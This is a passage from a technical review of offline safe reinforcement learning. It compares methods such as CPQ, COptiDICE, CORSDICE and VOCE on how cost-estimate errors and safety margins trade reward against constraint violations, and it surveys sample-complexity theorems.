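They compared CPQ with BCQ-Lagrangian, BEAR-Lagrangian, Constrained Batch Policy Learning (CBPL, by Le, Voloshin and Yue), and plain imitation of the safe controller's steps.

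CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian while staying within the cost limit, and BCQ-Lagrangian did better than BEAR-Lagrangian. CBPL diverged on all three robots, which Xu and colleagues attribute to large errors on out-of-distribution actions. They also report that CPQ adapted to different cost limits without new data, whereas imitation of the safe controller is tied to the limit that controller was trained for.

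Xu and colleagues tried four MMD thresholds for BEAR-Lagrangian, from 0.01 to 0.5, and four sizes of adjustment for BCQ-Lagrangian, from 0.005 to 0.15, so the baselines did not lose merely because of one badly chosen distance from the data. This is some evidence for their criticism of the combined method. But CPQ dropped the divergence term, replaced the cost multiplier with a filter and added a detector at the same time, so the comparison does not show how much each change helped.

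Using torque as the cost also suited CPQ. With a discount factor of 0.995, a limit of 30 allows a steady torque cost of 0.15 per step. A running robot uses torque all the time, so its future cost is probably similar from one state to the next, and limiting that cost in every state is little different from limiting the average. The loss in the weather example arises when costs vary a lot between states, as collision costs do. Torque costs are also easy for a critic to learn, since they depend directly on the action and appear in every recorded step. Collisions are rarer and may occur long after the action that caused them.

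Tests on three robots with one mixture of data can show that CPQ works better than the combined method under those conditions, but not how its advantage depends on the share of unsafe data, which largely determines how strongly the divergence and cost limits conflict. Testing shares from 10% to 90% would address that. The tests also cannot show how over-cautious CPQ is, because the best safe reward that the data allow is unknown. CPQ did beat imitation of the safe controller, so it must have gained something from the rest of the data. On more varied tasks, *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports negative returns for CPQ in simulated driving and average costs above the limit in robot control.

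## What happens when the estimated cost is wrong?

CPQ deliberately raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, but a critic can also misjudge the cost of familiar ones. As long as the cost estimates are right, errors in the reward estimates can only reduce the policy's reward. Errors in the cost estimates can reduce its reward or make it break the cost limit. As noted earlier, reward estimates only have to rank actions correctly, while cost estimates have to be accurate. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the same asymmetry.

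### A 20% error in either direction

If a critic underestimates every reward by 20%, the ranking of the actions stays the same, so the agent makes the same choices. If the agent weighs reward against cost, the multiplier on cost settles 20% lower and the policy still doesn't change.

A 20% error in every cost estimate has the same effect as moving the limit. In the earlier example, the gentle gait earns 1,000 at a cost of 20, the fast gait earns 3,000 at a cost of 60, and the agent chooses between them at random before each run. With a limit of 30, the results are:

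| Cost estimates | Highest true cost that passes | Share of fast runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 37.5 | 44% | 1,875 |
| Correct | 30 | 25% | 1,500 |
| 20% too high | 25 | 12.5% | 1,250 |

With the low estimates, the policy exceeds the cost limit by 7.5 units. With the high estimates, it stays 5 units under the limit and gives up 250 in reward.

The same errors can move the multiplier in the wrong direction. Suppose the limit is 30, the true cost is 34 and the step size is 0.1, so the multiplier should rise by 0.4. If the estimates are 20% too low, the estimated cost is 27.2 and the multiplier falls by 0.28. If the true cost is 26 and the estimates are 20% too high, the estimated cost is 31.2 and the multiplier rises by 0.12 when it should fall by 0.4. These reversals happen only when the true cost is fairly close to the limit, which is where the multiplier is supposed to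 keep it.

Underestimates are more likely than overestimates, because the search for low-cost actions favors those whose cost the critic underestimates. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this happens whenever the multiplier is above zero. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds that the bias arises particularly during violations, when the policy most needs correcting, because training then concentrates on reducing cost.

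Wu and colleagues compared the cost estimates of a standard actor-critic method with a cost multiplier against the average cost over 100 test runs, on a hopping robot and a navigation task. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often broke the limit, even though the agent could collect new data, which an offline agent cannot do. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) still lists biased cost estimates as a cause of violations in methods of this kind.

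### The price of a margin

The usual protection is to add a safety margin by deliberately estimating the cost too high. The more uncertain the estimate, the more reward this margin sacrifices. In the gait example, allowing one more unit of cost raises the reward by 50. Suppose the error in the estimate is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. To have a 95% chance of meeting the limit of 30, the policy has to aim for an estimated cost of $30 - 1.64 \times 5 = 21.8$, and it earns a reward of about 1,090 instead of 1,500. With a standard deviation of 1, it can aim for 28.4 and earn about 1,420.

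A more accurate cost estimate allows a smaller safety margin, which recovers reward without adding risk. If the best available policy's cost is already well below the limit, the margin does not reduce reward.

### COptiDICE

COptiDICE works with the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits, instead of training critics. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's average reward and cost per step, $\bar R(d)$ and $\bar C(d)$, are then simple weighted sums, and finding the best safe policy is a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are linear in $d$. To keep the policy near the data, Lee and colleagues add an $f$-divergence from the data's own distribution $d_D$:

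$$\max_{d \ge 0}\ \bar R(d) - \alpha D_f(d, d_D) \quad \text{s.t.} \quad \bar C(d) \le \bar l.$$

Here $\bar l = (1-\gamma)\,l$ is the limit per step, which is 0.3 for a limit of 30 and $\gamma = 0.99$. A further set of constraints ensures that some policy could really produce $d$. For every state $s'$, the time spent there must match the rate of arrival:

$$\sum_{a'} d(s',a') = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, d(s,a),$$

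where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states.

COptiDICE applies the cost limit to the states that the policy visits. This removes one fault of the combined method, which averages the cost over recorded states whether or not the policy would visit them.

The transition probabilities $P$ are unknown, so the method solves for the correction weights $w(s,a) = d(s,a)/d_D(s,a)$ instead. A weight of 3 means that the new policy takes that action in that state three times as often as the data show. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the cost limit and a multiplier $\nu(s)$ for each arrival constraint, define

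$$e(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s).$$

This is the advantage of an action after paying for its cost, with $\nu$ in the role of a value function. The best weights then have a closed form:

$$w^*(s,a) = \max\Big(0,\ (f')^{-1}\big(e(s,a)/\alpha\big)\Big).$$

For the chi-squared choice $f(x) = \tfrac12(x-1)^2$, this is $\max(0,\ 1 + e/\alpha)$. Substituting the weights back leaves a single convex problem:

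$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0,\ \nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{d_D}\big[w^* e - \alpha f(w^*)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s_0)] + \lambda \bar l.$$

Every term is an average over recorded data, so the method never has to evaluate an unrecorded action. It also doesn't have to balance separate objectives for a policy, its critics and a multiplier. It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their weights. The problem is convex when $\nu$ is a table, but not in the parameters of a neural network.

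In the earlier three-action example, the plain, costly and rare actions make up 50%, 45% and 5% of the data, and the cost limit is 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, their weights are 1.5, 0.22 and 3, and the policy earns 1.43. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 raises this to 2.35. For any $\alpha$ up to about 0.083, the plain action's weight is zero and the policy earns the full 2.55.

The divergence still penalizes the rare action for being rare. But in their tests on small problems, Lee and colleagues set $\alpha = 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded runs, so the penalty weakens as the dataset grows, unlike a fixed KL limit. If the same rule is applied to 20 recorded decisions, $\alpha = 0.05$ and the policy takes the rare action 90% of the time based on one observation.

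### The upper bound on cost

The plain estimate of the policy's cost is the weighted average $\mathbb{E}_{d_D}[w\,c]$, which can easily be wrong when a few samples have large weights. COptiDICE replaces it with the highest cost that a slightly different dataset would have given:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[w\,c] \quad \text{s.t.} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p, d_D) \le \epsilon.$$

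The distribution $\tilde p$ reweights the recorded samples and must also satisfy the arrival constraints. This problem too reduces to a minimization over recorded data, and the multiplier $\lambda$ then depends on the bound instead of the plain estimate.

For small $\epsilon$, and ignoring the arrival constraints, the margin is about $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ times the standard deviation of $w\,c$ across samples. The tests on small problems used $\epsilon = 0.1/N$, which makes the margin about 0.14 standard deviations with 10 recorded runs and 0.01 with 2,000. In the three-action example with 20 decisions, the bound on the best policy's cost is about 0.11, so the policy has to cut the costly action's share from 10% to 9%, which loses almost no reward.

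The bound cannot protect against costs that the data do not show. The rare action appears once in those 20 decisions, without a collision, so its estimated cost stays zero however the data are reweighted. COptiDICE also treats the weights $w$ as correct when it computes the bound. CoinDICE, the earlier method that inspired it, searches over the weights as well and has a proof that its bound holds with a chosen probability as the dataset grows. COptiDICE avoids that computationally demanding search, but the proof doesn't apply to it.

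### Tests with and without the bound

Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 random problems with 50 states, four actions and a limit of 0.1 on the cost per step. One action always had zero cost, so a safe policy always existed. The data came from a policy with a cost of either 0.09 or 0.11, and the datasets ranged from 10 to 2,000 runs.

With data from the safer policy, COptiDICE improved on that policy's reward even without the bound, but the bound made it keep to the limit much more strictly. With data from the policy at 0.11, COptiDICE severely exceeded the limit without the bound but generally stayed within it when the bound was added. The bound reduced reward most clearly for very small datasets, where the margin is widest.

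The violations probably occur because unsafe data leave the optimizer with an estimated cost right at the limit, where any underestimate means the true cost exceeds it. Tests with limits from 0.08 to 0.12 on the same data fit this explanation, since the methods without a bound failed mainly at the lower limits. Lee and colleagues attribute the violations to the pull of unsafe data, but that can't be the whole explanation. However strong the pull, the multiplier can rise until the estimated cost meets the limit, so the policy would have been safe if the estimates had been exact.

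The other tests used four simulated control tasks, one with a pole on a cart and three with walking robots. A step had a cost of 1 if it broke a safety rule, and the limit allowed this on 10% or 30% of steps, depending on the task. When 80% of the recorded runs were safe, COptiDICE without the bound still often exceeded the limit. With the bound, it did so less and earned significantly more reward than imitating the data did. On one walking robot, the researchers also lowered the share of safe runs to 50% and then 20%. Rewards and costs rose for every method, and the version without the bound far exceeded the limit when most of the data were unsafe.

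C-CRR, one of the baselines, resembles the combined method from 2021. It imitates recorded actions with exponential weights and has a cost critic and a cost multiplier. On the three walking robots, it had lower cost than plain imitation but also lower reward. Plain imitation generally met the cost limit on these data, so C-CRR was over-cautious there. This may be partly because its multiplier responds to the average estimated cost over recorded states and actions, not those of the learned policy.

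### The wrong weights in semi-gradient DICE

COptiDICE did less well on larger tasks. In tests by Kim, Seo and colleagues (*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), its average cost exceeded the limit in all three groups of benchmark tasks. For reward-only problems, researchers had improved methods in this family with semi-gradient updates, which treat the next state's value $\nu(s')$ as a fixed target, as Q-learning does, and adjust only $\nu(s)$.

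The original method can give every action in a recorded state a weight of zero. Weighted imitation then learns nothing about that state, and the robot has no guidance if it ends up there. Semi-gradient updates also avoid this problem, because they give at least one action in every state a positive weight.

Kim and colleagues found that these updates also change what the weights mean. They prove that the new weights satisfy

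$$\sum_a w(s,a)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = 1$$

in every state. The weights therefore describe how the policy's choice of action differs from the data, but not how often the policy visits each state. If an algorithm uses them in the cost formula, it estimates what the policy would cost in the recorded states rather than in the states it would reach.

Suppose half the recorded steps are in a quiet lane, with a cost of 0.1 per step, and half are in a busy lane, with a cost of 0.5. The faulty estimate is 0.3 for any policy that behaves the same way within each lane. A policy that spends 90% of its time in the busy lane has a true cost of 0.46, and one that spends 90% of its time in the quiet lane has a true cost of 0.14. The same error can therefore cause violations under a limit of 0.3, because the algorithm would accept the first policy although it is unsafe, and over-caution under a limit of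 0.2, because it would reject the second although it is safe.

The corrected algorithm, CORSDICE, learns a second set of weights, $w(s)$, for how often the policy visits each state compared with the data. The arrival constraints determine these weights once the action weights $w(a \mid s)$ are known. CORSDICE then estimates the cost as $\mathbb{E}_{d_D}[w(s)\,w(a \mid s)\,c(s,a)]$ and uses this estimate to update the multiplier. It trains an extra network to average over actions and next states, because using a single sample would bias the result.

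To test the correction, Kim and colleagues compared estimated and actual returns on three robot tasks. DualDICE and IHOPE are existing estimation methods, and the numbers are root-mean-square errors:

| Robot | Action weights only | With state weights | DualDICE | IHOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90.6 | 20.7 | 58.1 | 78.6 |
| Half-cheetah | 87.6 | 26.4 | 162.8 | 57.9 |
| Walker | 111.6 | 9.2 | 20.5 | 90.0 |

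State weights cut the error by 70% to 92%. These tests measured reward, but the cost estimate uses the same weights.

CORSDICE also stayed within the cost limit on all 38 tasks of Liu and colleagues' benchmark, and Kim and colleagues report that it outperformed the baselines on 27 of them. Its average rewards in the three groups of tasks were 0.40, 0.54 and 0.62, compared with 0.35, 0.49 and 0.45 for imitating the safe recordings. But on a swimming robot with a speed limit, CORSDICE earned a reward of 0.09 at a normalized cost of 0.38, while imitation earned 0.47 at a cost of 0.31. CORSDICE was therefore over-cautious on this task by at least 0.38 in reward, even though its cost was well below the limit.

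CORSDICE adds no margin to its estimate. If errors were equally likely in both directions and the estimate were exactly at the limit, the true cost would exceed the limit about half the time. Better accuracy alone therefore can't explain why all 38 results were safe. The limit may not have constrained the policy in some tasks, or the remaining errors may have been mostly overestimates.

A version of CORSDICE with a diffusion model, tested under a tighter limit, also stayed safe on every task, as did the feasibility-guided method of Zheng and colleagues. The CORSDICE version had a higher average reward than their method in two of the three task groups and about the same in the third.

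### Margins from sparse data

Another way to set the margin is to raise costs where data are scarce. Cho and Sun (2024), in *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, multiply each recorded cost by

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the action appears in that state. With $\alpha = 1$, the cost doubles for an action seen once and rises by 10% for an action seen 100 times. The margin therefore shrinks as evidence accumulates, which makes it less likely to penalize an action that is uncommon but well documented. But because it multiplies the cost, an action whose recorded cost is zero gets no margin, however rare it is.

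Counting does not work when states rarely repeat. For continuous tasks, Cho and Sun group the recorded states into clusters and raise costs in clusters whose members lie far from the center. The cost multiplier grows exponentially with the standardized spread. If the spreads are normally distributed, the multiplier in a large batch is about 1.6 for a state whose cluster has a spread one standard deviation above average, and about 4.5 at two standard deviations. The multiplier depends only on the state, so a rare action in a common state gets no extra margin. A wide cluster can also get a large multiplier even if it contains plenty of data.

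The researchers used these multipliers in place of COptiDICE's bound. On random problems like those of Lee and colleagues, with ten random seeds, the results were close to those with the bound and took less computation. On the pole-balancing task, the method earned more reward than both COptiDICE with its bound and a version that multiplied every cost by the same constant, which is equivalent to lowering the cost limit. This suggests that a margin reduces reward less if it applies mainly where data are sparse. However, pole-balancing was the only continuous task, and the researchers chose the constant by trial and error.

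### Margins from a pessimistic critic

*VOCE* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains the cost critic to overestimate, much as CPQ does, but without a filter. In the "variational" part of the method, VOCE first computes an improved action distribution in closed form, using both critics, a cost multiplier and a limit on KL divergence, and then trains the policy to imitate that distribution. The KL limit restricts how far each update moves from the current policy, not from the data, so repeated updates can take the policy far from the recorded behavior. The method therefore relies on pessimistic critics to keep the policy away from unfamiliar actions.

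At each update, the critic adds a surcharge of

$$\chi\,\frac{\pi_R(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}$$

to its usual target, where $\pi_R$ is a distribution chosen to produce unfamiliar actions and $\chi$ is a fixed weight. As in CPQ, the margin depends on how rare an action is relative to others in the data. Guan and colleagues prove that the result is an upper bound on the true cost if $\chi$ is large enough, and the required value falls with the square root of the number of observations.

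The same $\chi$ applies everywhere, so it has to be large enough for the action seen least often among those the proof covers. Suppose costs are at most 1 per step, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the frequency ratio and the constant in the proof are both 1. An action seen 100 times then needs a $\chi$ of 10, while one seen 10,000 times needs only 1. With $\chi = 10$, the surcharges along a run can add up to 1,000, although the true total cost cannot exceed 100. A $\chi$ large enough to satisfy the proof would let the policy do almost nothing, so in practice $\chi$ has to be smaller and the guarantee no longer applies.

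In an ablation on four navigation tasks, removing the pessimism about cost (the cost surcharge) left the reward about the same or raised it, but the cost exceeded the limit on some tasks. Removing the pessimism about reward made the reward fall markedly. Each result is an average over only three random seeds.

VOCE also earned its highest rewards when about 70% to 90% of the recorded runs were safe, rather than all of them. This supports Xu and colleagues' point that unsafe recordings can contain useful behavior. But when few of the runs were safe, VOCE exceeded the limit on the harder tasks.

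### Margins from disagreement between critics

Like DRCORL, the method of Wu and colleagues averages the estimates of several cost critics and adds $k$ times their standard deviation. If four critics estimate a policy's cost at 24, 26, 28 and 30, the average is 27 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. Under a limit of 30, the policy passes with $k = 0.5$, which gives 28.1, but fails with $k = 2$, which gives 31.5. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the highest estimate, which here is 30.

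In tests on three tasks, a larger $k$ generally lowered the cost, but too large a value limited the reward. With $k = 0$, the policy never became reliably safe on two of the tasks. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of error, because critics can agree and all be wrong. On a navigation task where costs were rare, even the padded estimate did not overestimate the cost early in training.

To recover some of the lost reward, Wu and colleagues add a second component, local policy convexification. It adds a quadratic penalty on the gap between the padded cost estimate $\hat C$ and the limit, which replaces the multiplier $\lambda$ in the policy update with

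$$\tilde\lambda = \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \rho\,(\hat C - l)\big).$$

With $\lambda = 5$, $\rho = 1$ and a limit of 30, the effective multiplier is 9 when the estimated cost is 34, 2 when it is 27, and 0 when it is 24. The penalty therefore rises as soon as the policy crosses the limit and eases as soon as it returns, while $\lambda$ adjusts slowly. The first term of the PID rule has the same effect. A large enough $\rho$ also makes the problem convex near a good policy, so training settles there instead of oscillating.

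Steadier training then narrows the margin because the agent keeps collecting data near the same policy. The critics' estimates of its cost move closer together, and the padded estimate approaches the true cost. With both components and $k = 0.5$, the agent broke the limit much less often during training than with the margin alone and $k = 2$. Setting $\rho$ too high slowed the improvement in reward.

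An offline agent would get only part of this benefit. The quadratic penalty could still damp oscillations, but without new data, the critics' estimates for rare actions might still differ however long training lasted. Wu and colleagues leave the fully offline case to future work.

The closest test was on an advertising platform, with 204.8 million bids from 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The bidding policy could change only once a week, and the goal was to maximize payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. The method brought in 656 units of payment in the first week and 226 in the fourth, compared with 433 and 96 for the next best method. Its violation rate fell from 31% to 17%, while the other method's fell from 32% to 20%. The margin evidently did not put the method at a disadvantage in payments. But each week's bids became training data for the next week's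 policy, so retraining could have corrected errors in the critics that would have remained with a fixed dataset.

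## Do theorems show that a near-optimal safe policy can be learned offline?

Theorems do show this, but under assumptions that few real datasets meet. Several algorithms provably come as close as desired to the best safe policy if the data contain enough recorded steps and cover that policy. The practical methods based on this theory keep its structure but usually drop its assumptions, and some are clearly over-cautious or unsafe in tests.

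### What a guarantee promises

A sample-complexity guarantee states how many recorded steps $n$ an algorithm needs for a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$. In this field, it typically promises that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat\pi) \ge R(\pi^*) - \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad C(\hat\pi) \le l + \epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best safe policy in the real environment. One inequality limits the lost reward and the other limits the violation, so such a theorem addresses both faults. The required $n$ usually grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. The error therefore falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and halving it takes four times as much data.

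In the theorems, rewards and costs are scaled to between 0 and 1 per step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a policy's total discounted reward and total discounted cost can each be at most 100. The theorems also depend on three kinds of assumption.

**Coverage.** The usual measure is the largest of the correction weights that COptiDICE uses, which compare a policy's time on each state and action with the data's:

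$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}.$$

In the three-action example, the best policy takes the rare action 90% of the time and it makes up 5% of the data, so the coefficient is 18. A KL limit would forbid such a policy however large the dataset, whereas in a theorem a high coefficient only raises the amount of data needed.

Some theorems require the data to cover one good policy, while others require coverage of every policy the algorithm might consider. In the robot recordings, the gentle controller supplied half the steps, so its coefficient is about 2 at most. The recordings don't cover a policy that throws the robot on its back, because neither controller did that. Covering all policies would mean recording every kind of failure, and owners turn to offline learning to avoid such failures.

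**Representation.** The learned functions must be able to express the right answers. Realizability requires the critic's function class to contain the true value function of every candidate policy. Bellman completeness is a stronger condition, which requires the Bellman update of any function in the class to be in the class too. A class that contains only a policy's true value function is complete for that policy, because the update leaves the function unchanged. Adding a wrong function breaks completeness unless the class also contains its update, the update of that update, and so on. Using a larger neural network can therefore improve realizability but worsen completeness.

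**A strictly safe policy.** Some policy $\tilde\pi$ must stay below the limit by a margin $\varphi$ per step, so that $C(\tilde\pi) \le l - \varphi/(1-\gamma)$. With a limit of 30 and the gentle gait's cost of 20, $\varphi$ is 0.1. This margin, known as Slater's condition, bounds the correct Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$. At $\lambda^*$, no policy has a higher penalized value than the best safe one, so

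$$R(\pi^*) \ge R(\tilde\pi) + \lambda^*\big(l - C(\tilde\pi)\big) \ge \frac{\lambda^*\varphi}{1-\gamma}.$$

Since $R(\pi^*)$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the multiplier is at most $1/\varphi$, here 10. Algorithms in this family typically cap it at $1+1/\varphi$, here 11. Without a strictly safe policy, the multiplier may be unbounded, as in the first row of the earlier table of KL limits. Because costs are never negative, no policy can satisfy a limit of zero expected cost with a margin, so theorems that rely on $\varphi$ do not apply to that limit.

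### Early results and a lower bound

Le, Voloshin and Yue gave an early guarantee in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019). Their algorithm, CBPL, alternates between two steps. Offline Q-learning finds a policy for the reward minus the priced cost, and an online optimization rule then adjusts the price. According to Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the required number of steps grows as

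$$\frac{C_\infty\,(\dim_F + \log(1/\delta))}{(1-\gamma)^{10}\,\epsilon^2}$$

for one cost limit, where $\dim_F$ measures the complexity of the function class. The coefficient $C_\infty$ must cover every sequence of policies, including those that switch policy at each step, and the class must be Bellman complete. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-10}$ alone is $10^{20}$. Data from two controllers come nowhere near such coverage, which may help explain why CBPL diverged on all three of Xu and colleagues' robots.

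Another approach is to estimate the transition probabilities from the data and solve the constrained problem in the resulting model. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the solution is near-optimal if the model evaluates all the relevant policies accurately at once. The margin matters here too. In the gait example, suppose that the limit is 30 and every cost estimate is within 1 of the truth. The best safe policy may then have an estimated cost of 31 and appear to break the limit. Using the gentle gait, which costs 10 less than the limit, on 10% of runs brings the estimate down to 30 and lowers the reward from 1,500 to 1,450. With a margin of 2 instead of 10, the gentle gait would be needed on half the runs.

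Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, ask how little data could possibly suffice. For problems with $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $I$ cost limits, they prove that every algorithm needs a number of steps of order

$$\frac{\min\{|S||A|,\ |S|+I\}\;C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $C^*$ is the coverage coefficient of a single good policy. The count $|S|+I$ has a natural reading. The linear program behind COptiDICE has one arrival constraint per state and one constraint per cost limit, so some optimal solution uses at most $|S|+I$ state–action pairs. With one cost limit, the best policy needs to randomize in at most one state.

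The DPDL algorithm needs about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times more data than this minimum, ignoring logarithms, and guarantees zero violation of the limit. So for problems small enough to put in a table, near-optimal safe learning is possible even if the data doesn't cover every policy. Large problems remain difficult because the learner has to generalize between states.

### The proof as a two-player game

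Hong and colleagues studied that case with the primal-dual-critic algorithm (PDCA). They analyze training as a repeated game whose payoff is the Lagrangian $L(\pi,\lambda)$, the reward minus $\lambda$ times the excess cost, with $\lambda$ between 0 and a cap $B$. In round $k$, the policy player picks a policy $\pi_k$ to raise the payoff, and then the multiplier player picks $\lambda_k$ to lower it. Because the payoff is linear in $\lambda$, the multiplier player's best choice is $B$ if the policy's estimated cost exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The policy player must choose $\pi_k$ before seeing $\lambda_k$, so it uses a no-regret rule, which over many rounds does nearly as well as the best fixed policy would have done. One such rule multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its penalized value.

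Let $\bar\pi$ be the mixture that picks one of the policies at random and follows it for a whole run, and let $\bar\lambda$ be the average multiplier. Adding up the two players' shortfalls gives

$$L(\pi^*,\bar\lambda) \le L(\bar\pi,\lambda) + \xi \qquad\text{for every } \lambda \in [0,B].$$

The error $\xi$ (not the divergence limit of earlier sections) shrinks with more data and more rounds. Both guarantees follow from this inequality:

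1. For reward, set $\lambda=0$. The right side becomes $R(\bar\pi)+\xi$. The left side is at least $R(\pi^*)$, because $\pi^*$ respects the limit. Hence $R(\bar\pi)\ge R(\pi^*)-\xi$.
2. For cost, suppose that $\bar\pi$ exceeds the limit by $v$, and set $\lambda=B$. Then $R(\pi^*) \le R(\bar\pi) - Bv + \xi$. But exceeding the limit by $v$ can gain at most $\lambda^*v$ in reward over the best safe policy, so $(B-\lambda^*)\,v \le \xi$. With $B = 1+1/\varphi$, the violation $v$ is at most $\xi$.

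The cap must therefore be higher than the correct multiplier, or the reward gained by breaking the limit can exceed the penalty. The guarantee also applies only to the mixture of the rounds' policies. In the gait example, the rounds could alternate between fast and gentle policies indefinitely while the mixture approaches the correct share of fast runs, 25%.

PDCA needs a number of steps of order

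$$\frac{C_2^2\,\log(|F||\Pi||W|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varphi^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

for one cost limit. Here $F$, $\Pi$ and $W$ are the classes of value functions, policies and correction weights. The coefficient $C_2$ is the root mean square of the ratio $d^\pi/d_D$ over the data, so a few poorly covered states matter less than they do for $C_\infty$. PDCA replaces Bellman completeness with realizability, plus the requirement that $W$ contain the correction weights of the best safe policy. Some extra requirement is unavoidable, because Foster and colleagues (2022) proved that coverage and realizable values alone do not suffice.

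The data must still cover every candidate policy because of the multiplier player. Improving reward only requires comparing the current policy with $\pi^*$, but setting the multiplier requires knowing whether the current policy's cost is above or below the limit, even if that policy is a poor one from early in training. The asymmetry between reward and cost estimates therefore also appears in the theory, where cost estimates need broader data coverage.

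### A stricter target

The basic theorem allows a small violation of the limit. To remove it, Hong and colleagues run PDCA with a slightly lower limit, $l - \varphi\epsilon$, and cap the multiplier at $5/\varphi$. The mixture then satisfies the true limit, and the amount of data needed stays of the same order. Lowering the limit reduces reward by at most $\varphi\epsilon \times 5/\varphi = 5\epsilon$, and error in solving the game reduces it by at most another $2\epsilon$. With $\varphi=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and a true limit of 30, PDCA runs with a limit of 29.95 and loses at most 3.5 of a possible 100 in reward.

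Such a thin margin suffices because the high cap makes the penalty for any overshoot large, and because the theorem assumes enough data for accurate estimates. The theorem further assumes that $W$ also contains the weights of the best policy under a noticeably stricter limit. Without its coverage term, logarithm and unknown constant, the formula for the data needed to reach this accuracy gives 40 billion recorded steps. Xu and colleagues had two million. The formula gives an amount that suffices in the worst case, so a real task may need far less, but it provides no guarantee for a policy trained on only two million steps.

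For simulated robots, Hong and colleagues tested a version of PDCA that uses neural networks and small batches and treats the bound on the correction weights as a setting to tune. Its average cost was 2.3 to 3.5 times the limit on four of the benchmark tasks. On small random problems with 10 states, which are closer to the theory, PDCA did better than CBPL and about as well as COptiDICE.

### Covering only one good policy

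Two later results remove the need to cover every policy. Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in $d$ known features of each state and action. Their algorithm does not estimate the cost of each intermediate policy. It searches over weighted averages of the recorded features, with no weight above $C^*$, and reads the cost directly from that average. The required data are of order

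$$\frac{(C^*)^2\,d^3}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varphi^2\,\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms, with $\epsilon$ now measured per step. Converted to total reward, the power of $1-\gamma$ is 4, as for PDCA. A previous algorithm for the reward-only version of this setting needed $1/\epsilon^4$, because it ran one optimization inside another and each step consumed fresh data. A stricter target again gives exact safety, if the data cover a second policy as well. The main restriction is the linear model, since nobody hands a robot's designer features in which its dynamics are exactly linear.

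Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, drop the linear model. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, has an error per step of order

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{\log(|W||\Pi||Q|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the class of critics. The theorem needs coverage of one optimal policy, a class $W$ that contains that policy's correction weights, a strictly safe policy, and critics that can represent the value of every candidate policy. So it relaxes the demand on the data but keeps a strong demand on the function class.

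Ko and colleagues show why with a small counterexample. From the start, action R leads to state $r_1$ three times in four. The algorithm can settle on a solution that takes R but assigns zero probability to visiting $r_1$, which is impossible. The value functions are meant to detect such inconsistencies, but the class here contains only the optimal value function, which doesn't detect this one. Because the solution never visits $r_1$, it doesn't specify how to act there, and the resulting policy takes the worse action. It earns 0.625 instead of 1. The loss comes entirely from the function class, since it would remain with unlimited data and the cost constraint has no effect in this example.

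They also find a weakness in the last step of COptiDICE, which turns correction weights into a policy by weighted imitation. In another constructed problem with two candidate policies, the weights identify the right one, but imitation from samples picks the wrong one at least a quarter of the time, however large the dataset. The wrong policy earns a seventh as much as the right one. PDOCRL avoids this step by optimizing the policy directly.

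| Result | Policies the data must cover | What the functions must represent | Growth in $1/\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBPL (2019) | All, including changing sequences | Every Bellman update of every critic | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| DPDL (2022) | One good policy | Nothing extra, since it uses a table | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| PDCA (2023) | All candidates | Values of all candidates, weights of the best | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
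| Linear model (2024) | One good policy | Linear rewards, costs and transitions | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| PDOCRL (2025) | One good policy | Values of all candidates, weights of the best | $1/\epsilon^2$ |

The rate in $\epsilon$ has hardly changed since 2019. What has improved is how much the data must contain.

### O3SRL

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* tries to turn this game into a method that works with ordinary offline algorithms. Its method, O3SRL, folds the cost into the reward at a given multiplier:

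$$r' = r - \lambda\,\big(c - (1-\gamma)\,l\big).$$

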